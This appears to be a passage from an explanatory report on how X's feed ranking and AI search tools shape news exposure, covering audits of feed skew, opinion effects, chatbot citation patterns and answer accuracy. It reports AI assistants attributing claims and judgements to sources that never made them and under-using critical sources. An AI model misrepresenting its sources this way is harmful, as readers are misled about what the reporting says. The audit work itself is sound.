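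The researchers recruited 806 American users in February 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought Twitter. Each user served as their own comparison instead of being assigned to one feed. A browser extension saved the first ten tweets from the user's ranked feed, while the researchers collected the ten latest tweets from followed accounts. The user then rated all of them in random order. The table gives the difference between the feeds in standard deviations, which measure how much the chronological tweets varied.

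| Users' ratings | Ranked minus chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +.75 |
| Partisanship | +.24 |
| Hostility to political opponents | +.24 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −.18 |

For example, if 10% of the chronological tweets had been hostile, a difference of .24 would mean that about 17% of the tweets in the ranked feed were hostile.

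Users slightly preferred the tweets in the ranked feed overall, but they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. So the ranking wasn't just selecting the political tweets they would have chosen themselves.

Users' ratings of tone may be biased, since someone who dislikes a tweet may also judge it angrier. Milli and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 answer the same questions about the tweets' content and found effects in the same direction. GPT-4's ratings don't depend on whether the user disliked the tweet, but they were based only on the text, not on images or linked pages. They support the direction of the effects more than their exact size.

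The researchers also simulated a feed of the ten tweets each user most wanted to see, out of the 20 or so collected. It was less angry and less hostile than the ranked feed. But almost all the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Giving people what they say they want could therefore leave them with a more one-sided feed. (Half of the pool came from the ranked feed, so it may have contained few polite tweets from opponents.)

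### The skew towards the right since 2023

*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* reanalysed the same feeds by account. The researchers matched 188 right-leaning participants with 188 left-leaning ones and labelled each account by which side's participants followed it. Right-leaning accounts gained visibility in the ranked feeds and left-leaning ones lost it. Musk's account appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 of the 376 participants and the ranked feeds of 179. The *New York Times*, the Associated Press, CNN and the *Washington Post* were among the ten most widely shown accounts in the chronological feeds, but none made the top ten in the ranked feeds.

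The right's advantage disappeared when the researchers controlled for how agitating an account's posts were, whether the account was verified, and whether Musk had replied to or retweeted it. This makes it less likely that a rule directly favours right-wing accounts, though users see the same skew whatever its cause. If Musk mainly promotes people he agrees with, controlling for his attention also leaves out one way in which politics affects the feed.

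*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller skew in a much larger collection of posts from summer 2023. The field experiment had 4,965 participants, several hundred of whom ran a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts from both their feeds. Meta's language model Llama 3 labelled the posts by politics and account type.

| Share of posts | Chronological | Ranked |
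|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

Both feeds contained about twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones, presumably because 46% of participants were Democrats and only 21% Republicans. Ranking still raised the conservative share of political posts from 31.3% to 34.2%. In Democrats' feeds, it rose from 5.4% to 9.3%.

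Classifier errors could produce a gap this small. Suppose 36% of the political posts in both feeds were conservative and Llama never mislabelled other posts as conservative. If it recognised 95% of the conservative posts in the ranked feed and 87% in the chronological one, the measured shares would be 34.2% and 31.3%, as in the study. Llama might recognise more of them in the ranked feed because activists, who are more common there, tend to make their politics obvious. Gauthier and colleagues checked the labels against human annotators and repeated the analysis with a different kind of classifier. More reassuringly, the audits that labelled accounts by party or by their followers found a skew in the same direction, and their labels would have different errors.

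The drop in news posts is much too large for labelling errors to explain. Some of it probably comes from the baseline, since news organisations post often and a chronological feed gives more space to accounts that do. Comparing the ranked feed with one that gave each followed account equal space would show how much.

*Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024), an audit from the 2024 election, needs more careful interpretation because it uses a different baseline. It adapts Twitter's amplification ratio to sock puppets on X, but compares left-leaning or right-leaning accounts with politically balanced ones. If a senator appears five times per 1,000 tweets for left-leaning accounts and twice for balanced ones, the ratio is (5 + 1)/(2 + 1) − 1, or 100%. The ratio measures how much X tailors the feed to a user's politics, so a ranking that favoured the senator equally for everyone would score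 zero.

### Values and replies

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) measured whether posts fit the values that users said they held. In August 2026, several news outlets based more dramatic reports on the study, saying that X feeds its users "ragebait". The study covered 715 American users in September and October 2024. The researchers filled quotas for ethnicity, gender and party, although Stanford's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026) describes the users as randomly selected.

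Each participant completed a standard survey of 19 values, such as tradition, security and caring for others. A browser extension collected posts from the ranked and chronological feeds, and an AI model labelled the values each post expressed. The researchers did not assign participants to a feed or change what the feeds showed.

Posts from accounts that people followed tended to match their values, but the posts that X was more likely to promote tended to conflict with those values. X favoured posts about tradition, rules and public safety over posts about caring for people or protecting nature. In an article republished by Stuff, the researchers say that the mismatch was more than four times as large for Democrats as for Republicans. Such a ratio can be misleading when the smaller number is close to zero. For example, correlations of −.01 and −.04 differ by a factor of four, but both are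 very weak.

The proposed explanation is a feedback loop. People mostly liked and reposted what they agreed with, but the posts they replied to matched their values less well, and Democrats replied on average to posts that slightly conflicted with their values. Gault (2026), in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, reports that replies were only 6.8% of interactions. But if X weights replies heavily, arguing with a post could bring more posts like it.

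The evidence for the loop is weaker than the evidence for the mismatch. The researchers recorded replies during the 24 hours after they collected the feeds, and people can reply only to what they see. Democrats may therefore have replied to more conflicting posts because X was already showing them more such posts. The code X has published also omits the real ranking weights, so outsiders can't check how much a reply now counts.

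A simpler explanation is that X shows everyone more of what is popular. Petrova (2026) reports in *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values* that posts popular across the platform fitted Republicans' values better than Democrats'. Promoting them to everyone would create a larger mismatch for Democrats even if X ignored each user's replies. Only the personal feedback loop explanation predicts that a Democrat who argues constantly should get more conflicting posts than one with similar values and follows who never replies.

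Some of the same researchers have built a feed that users can sort by their own values. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) tested it in experiments with 141 and 250 people and found that the feeds fitted the participants' values. Such a feed might become one-sided, as the simulated feed in the 2023 study did.

### Effects on opinions

None of these skews shows that the feed changes anyone's mind. In the 2023 study, Milli and colleagues asked readers how each tweet made them feel about the two political sides. Ranked tweets made them feel worse about their opponents (by .17 standard deviations) and slightly better about their own side (by .08). But readers answered immediately after each tweet, so the ratings may reflect a reaction to the tweet more than any lasting change in the reader.

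Gauthier and colleagues tested for longer-term effects. They randomly assigned participants, recruited through the polling company YouGov, to the ranked or chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. About 85% said they had complied always or most of the time.

Before the experiment, 1,206 participants had been using the chronological feed. The table compares those who stayed on it with those who switched to the ranked one.

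| After seven weeks | Stayed chronological | Switched to ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritise issues important to Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% |
| Consider the investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% |
| Don't view Ukraine's president positively | 33.4% | 40.9% |
| Follow a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% |

Across all the questions on policy and current news combined, answers shifted .12 standard deviations towards conservative positions (95% interval .04 to .21). Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the shift, although the sample was too small to compare groups reliably. Party identification didn't change, nor did affective polarization, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one.

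For the 3,759 people who started on the ranked feed, switching to the chronological one had no detectable effect on opinions. A lack of data alone doesn't explain this, because an effect equal and opposite to that of switching to the ranked feed would have lowered their combined score by about .12. The score instead rose by .02, with a margin of error of roughly .04.

Gauthier and colleagues suggest that people keep following the accounts they discovered through the ranked feed. Among participants who had switched to the ranked feed, even the chronological feed contained 9 percentage points more posts from conservative accounts, although the uncertainty is large (2.6 to 15.5 points). People who had previously chosen the chronological feed may also differ in ways the survey didn't measure, such as how much they like to control what they see.

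If the explanation is right, comparing a long-time user's two feeds understates the algorithm's total effect, because the algorithm has already influenced the chronological one. Twitter's old control group was a better baseline in this respect, since its members had never had a ranked timeline. The explanation would also account for why academics working with Meta found no effect on political attitudes when they switched Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds in 2020, because that experiment only turned the algorithm off.

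The studies disagree most clearly about polarization. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) did find an effect, after only a week. The experiment used a browser extension during the 2024 US campaign to move hostile political posts up or down in people's own X feeds. It targeted the posts most likely to affect feelings about the other party, while changing the feed setting also brings in more entertainment and removes news. The results could both be right if hostile posts increase polarization but X's 2023 ranking didn't add enough of them to have a measurable effect over seven weeks.

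### Access under the Digital Services Act

Researchers outside X had to pay people to install software or change their settings, which kept the samples small and made it hard to confirm which feed people used. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers two other ways to get data from very large platforms. Both are only for research on systemic risks in the EU, such as risks to elections, so a study of American users' opinions wouldn't obviously qualify.

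Under one route, platforms must give eligible researchers access to data that is already public, such as posts and their like counts. The other route covers internal data and has been open since 29 October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect. To use it, researchers apply to a national regulator, which for X is usually the Irish one. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can protect the data. If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that sharing it would endanger security or trade secrets.

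On 5 December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million for breaking the Act, partly over access to public data. It found that X's terms of service barred eligible researchers from collecting this data independently, for instance by scraping, and that X's own access procedure unnecessarily hindered them. The fine also covered X's paid verification badges and its advertising archive.

X's internal data would be more useful than public posts for auditing the feed. Public posts include some of what the feed can draw on, but they don't show who saw them. Exposure logs could show what X displayed to users of each feed, without a browser extension. The logs still wouldn't replace random assignment, and Article 40 doesn't require a platform to run an experiment, so repeating Twitter's 2021 audit would depend on whether X still keeps a random control group.

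## AI search and chatbots: the news they cite and how they word it

A search engine or feed picks stories but leaves the wording to journalists. An AI assistant answering a question about the news also picks sources, but then writes its own account of them, so it can frame an event in a way none of its sources did. Few readers will notice, since people clicked on a source cited in Google's AI summaries in only 1% of visits, according to a 2025 Pew Research study cited in *Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026).

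### One question, two answers

Suppose someone asks two assistants why the city is closing Route 9, the invented bus line used earlier to illustrate frames. Both assistants cite the same articles, and everything they write is true. The frame of each sentence is in brackets.

- **Answer A:** The city will save 2 million a year by closing Route 9 (economic). Fares cover only a fifth of the line's costs (economic). The drivers' union opposes the closure (conflict). Some night workers will lose their only bus home (human interest).
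- **Answer B:** The council is closing Route 9 after a bitter fight with the drivers' union (conflict). The union accuses the mayor of breaking a promise (conflict). The mayor accuses the union of scaremongering (conflict). The closure will save 2 million a year (economic).

A classifier that gives each answer one dominant frame would label A economic and B conflict. Labelling each sentence keeps more detail, and the auditor can label the articles the same way.

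| Share of sentences | Available articles | Cited articles | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 30% | 50% | 25% | 75% |
| Economic | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Human interest | 20% | 25% | 25% | 0% |

The skew of an answer then has two parts:

selection skew = share in the cited articles − share in the available articles;

wording skew = share in the answer − share in the cited articles.

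For conflict, the selection skew is +20 points for both assistants. The wording skew is −25 for A and +25 for B, so A ends up 5 points below the available articles and B 45 points above them. An auditor who checked only the citations would find no difference between the two. Sentence labels also miss details such as the word "bitter" in answer B, which may not appear in any of the cited articles.

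The audits below each cover only part of this. Most examine either the citations or the answers.

### Which outlets the systems cite

Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, analysed 24,069 conversations from AI Search Arena, a site where people ask two AI search models the same question and pick the better answer. The conversations date from March to May 2025 and involve 12 models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. Of the 366,087 citations in the answers, 32,865 (9%) were to news outlets.

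| News citations | OpenAI | Google | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the 20 most cited outlets | 67.3% | 31.9% | 28.5% |
| Gini index (0 = all outlets cited equally) | .83 | .69 | .77 |
| To left-leaning outlets | 14.5% | 26.3% | 23.6% |
| To right-leaning outlets | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| To high-quality outlets | 96.2% | 92.2% | 89.7% |

Reuters received 22.8% of the OpenAI models' news citations, and the Associated Press received 12.2%. Models from the same company cited similar outlets, but the outlets often differed between companies.

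Yang describes the political pattern as a pronounced liberal bias. Like the site scores in the study of Google users, Yang's scores depend on which US party's voters share an outlet's links. Outlets below −.33 count as left-leaning and those above +.33 as right-leaning, but most citations go to outlets in between. CNN and the *New York Times* both count as centrist, so these shares can't be compared with the 71% for Apple News, which is based on AllSides' ratings.

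*El País*, *Le Monde* and the Russian outlet RBC have little to do with American politics but are labeled "left-leaning", presumably because the Americans who share them are mostly Democrats. They make up 3.9 of the 14.5 points for OpenAI. This labeling doesn't explain the near absence of right-leaning outlets as easily, though Yang has no baseline for what news was available to cite.

Yang's regressions control for the topic and purpose of each question. Yang also cites an audit in which Jaidka and Furniturewala used more than 80,000 queries to compare Google News with a search tool built from GPT-4o and a news database. The tool leaned slightly less left than Google News but returned more low-quality sources.

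Users didn't seem to care which outlets the answers cited. In 1,534 comparisons where both answers cited news, users tended to choose the longer answer, and their choice was not significantly related to the outlets' political leaning or quality.

Legal access also affects citations. Each day from 9 to 22 February 2026, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six chatbots about that day's BBC stories. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet never. The BBC tries to stop AI companies from collecting its articles without permission, so a low figure may mean only that a company complied with the BBC's restrictions. When answering questions in Hindi, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more than any other site.

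*How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) compared ordinary Google results with Gemini and AI Overviews (the summaries Google shows above its results) on questions about what US politicians are known for. The AI systems cited government sites less often and sources rated low or medium for credibility more often, although only about half of the sources had a rating.

### What journalists found in the answers

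*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, is the largest human evaluation of such answers. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries took part, working in 14 languages. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, they put 30 common questions, such as "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", to the free versions of ChatGPT (GPT-4o), Gemini (2.5 Flash), Copilot and Perplexity. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible.

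In all, 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. For each criterion, they recorded no issues, some issues or significant issues. An issue was significant if it could materially mislead a reader or otherwise seriously affect the answer.

| Significant issues | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Sourcing: claims not supported by the source, or no direct source | 31% |
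| Accuracy, including quotations | 20% |
| Missing context | 14% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 6% |
| Editorialising attributed to the broadcaster | 6% |
| At least one of these | 45% |

Gemini did worst, with significant issues in 76% of answers, compared with 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity. This was mostly due to its sourcing. On factual accuracy alone, excluding quotations, Gemini did best, according to the counts in the appendix, with significant errors in 14% of answers compared with 20% for ChatGPT.

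The editorialising criterion comes closest to measuring skewed wording. Journalists applied it when an answer added words that implied a judgement and weren't in the cited source. For example, ChatGPT attributed the view that Trump's tariff calculations were "simplistic" and "flawed" to the Belgian broadcaster RTBF, which had used neither word. The journalists found editorialising in 11% of the Gemini answers that drew on the broadcaster's content and under 4% of ChatGPT's. These figures don't cover frames created by omission. The missing-context criterion covers some of those, and Copilot did worst on it (23%), probably because its answers were the shortest.

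The ratings may depend heavily on who gave them. The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another. Each broadcaster rated only about 120 answers, but if the 23 sets of ratings differed only by chance, their shares would normally all fall between roughly 35% and 55%. The assistants may be worse in some languages, or some journalists may be stricter. The EBU trained the journalists and checked their work but doesn't report how often two of them agreed on the same answer. The journalists were also rating how the assistants, which compete with their organisations for an audience, had used those organisations' work.

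In an earlier round, published in February 2025, the BBC rated 51% of answers as having significant issues. Among the BBC's own ratings in the larger project, the share fell to 37%. Some of this improvement may come from easier questions, because the larger project had to choose its questions further in advance, so it included fewer fast-moving stories.

The EBU's members wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis, according to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. But the October 2025 figures were still in use when the EBU called for rules on AI and news in July 2026 (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026).

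Newer models do well on plain facts. In the February 2026 test by Suzgun and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% of 2,100 multiple-choice questions correctly, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4% and GPT-5 85.0%. The older GPT-4o mini scored 69.0%. In a one-day test in April without answer options, average accuracy fell from 87% to about 71%. Most errors in the main test came from finding the wrong article or none. An accurate answer can still have a wording skew, as both answers about Route 9 show.

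A system that writes an answer can also challenge a false claim in the question. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines in August 2026. The chatbots were more likely to dispute the false claims. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. But when Suzgun and colleagues slightly altered the facts in questions about recent news, models that had scored 88% to 96% fell to between 19% and 70%. Well-known propaganda is probably easier to catch because fact-checkers have already written about it.

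### How answers differ from their sources

Huang and colleagues compared answers with the pages they cite. They put 11,000 real Google queries to GPT-4o-mini with and without web search, to Google's AI Overviews (which run on a Gemini model) and to Perplexity's search with Grok 4.1 Fast. For a smaller sample of 1,100 queries per system, they measured how much of each answer came from each source:

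1. GPT-4o-mini split the answer into single factual statements.
2. A program cut every cited page into blocks of about 100 words.
3. A second model estimated the probability that each block supported each statement, and the researchers kept the highest value for each page.
4. They averaged these values for each page and compared the result with the average for all the pages cited in that answer.

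If three pages score .6, .5 and .1, their average is .4, so the answer under-uses the third page by 30 points. AI Overviews under-used pages with a negative tone by 13.8 points and social media and forums by 22.1. GPT-4o-mini with search under-used negative pages by only 3.7 points, a gap that was not significant.

If this is right, an AI Overview that cites several critical articles may still read as mostly favourable. But the method favours long pages, which have more blocks and so more chances of a high score. When the researchers averaged over the blocks instead, the large gap between short and long pages nearly vanished. Forum posts are often short, so their gap may partly have the same cause. Nobody checked the statements or the probabilities by hand.

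The paper's abstract also reports that adding search cuts hedging by up to 60% while preserving confident language. Words such as "maybe" made up 2.5% of GPT-4o-mini's answers without search, 1.5% with search and 1.0% of AI Overviews. But words such as "always" fell too, from 1.0% to 0.7% and 0.5%. The 60% figure compares models from two companies, so it doesn't isolate the effect of search. The baseline is a model answering from memory, when there is good reason to hedge. The study didn't count the hedges in the cited pages, so it can't show that answers are more confident than the evidence justifies.

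The queries date from around 2018 and cover topics such as music and travel, so the results may not hold for news. Huang and colleagues measured tone and coverage but didn't label frames or political slant.

Damião and colleagues counted political mentions in 205 chatbot answers before the 2024 elections. For the European election, ChatGPT-4o without web access mentioned the radical right more than any other political family, as the search engines did. In the US, Microsoft's Copilot, which could search the web, mentioned issues similar to those in Bing's results. This suggests that many of the issues a chatbot mentions come from its search engine, but only 77 answers covered the US.

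On disputed questions, an answer can also misrepresent how many people hold each view. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of AI search on Reddit, cites research in which AI summaries of social media discussions changed people's impression of the majority opinion. An auditor could measure this misrepresentation with the wording-skew formula by replacing frames with viewpoints and articles with the original comments.

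### Changing answers and hidden candidates

An assistant may answer the same question differently from one day to the next. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from the British fact-checkers' chatbot benchmark, is named after this problem. Suppose an assistant has an even chance of using a conflict frame on each of 30 questions. If an auditor asks each question once, the measured share of conflict frames has a margin of error of 18 points. Asking each question ten times cuts the margin to about 6 points for those 30 questions. Huang and colleagues set GPT-4o-mini's randomness to zero, which makes a test easier to repeat but may not match what users of the ordinary app see.

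An auditor can also see only the pages an answer cites, not the others the system retrieved. Google's ordinary results for the same query are a poor substitute. Huang and colleagues cite a study of 55,393 queries in which nearly 30% of the sites cited in AI Overviews didn't appear in those results. Even the cited pages can be hard to identify. Through Google's developer interface, Gemini returned redirect links that Suzgun and colleagues couldn't trace automatically to the original pages. An auditor can build a tool with a known pool of articles, as Jaidka and Furniturewala did, but the results then apply to that tool and not to a commercial product.

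Results also go out of date quickly. By 16 October 2025, five days before the EBU published its report, ChatGPT's free version had moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Companies have since released newer versions of the models that Suzgun and colleagues tested in February 2026. An auditor should therefore save the full text of every answer with its date, model version and links, so that others can later apply the same labels to old and new answers.

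### When one model judges another

Auditors often use a language model to label answers, because reading thousands of them takes people a long time. The labelling model may come from the same family as one of the systems under test, and it might favour a familiar style or share that system's blind spots. If a system uses "controversial" as a neutral word, a related model may well label it neutral. If the labelling model misses more loaded wording in the related system's answers than in another assistant's, it will create a false gap between them, like any classifier whose errors differ between feeds.

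The study by Suzgun and colleagues contains a partial test. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro graded the free-form answers against the correct ones, and all three gave the same verdict on 94.7% of them. Gemini 3 Pro was also one of the chatbots being tested, and Claude and GPT had relatives among the others. Only Grok 4 had none on the panel. If the judges had strongly favoured their relatives, Grok should have lost more than the others when the test changed from multiple choice to graded answers. It lost 13 points, less than the average of 16 to 17. (Gemini 3 Flash had also written the questions, so its lead of less than a point over Grok means little.)

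However, checking an answer against a known fact leaves a judge little room for interpretation. When a similar panel had to sort 1,497 errors into eight types, all three models agreed on only 54.5% of them. Choosing a frame is more like sorting errors than checking facts, so a judge's preferences could matter more.

*Left, Right, or Center?* (2026) examines whether models that seem centrist when they label news as left, centre or right are also centrist when they summarise it. If they aren't, a model's labelling accuracy is poor evidence of how it words its own answers.

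Using a judge model from a company whose systems aren't being tested removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but models from different companies can still share errors, as the three that labelled the French headlines probably did. The corrections described earlier are safer if the people who label each assistant's sample don't know which assistant wrote the answers.
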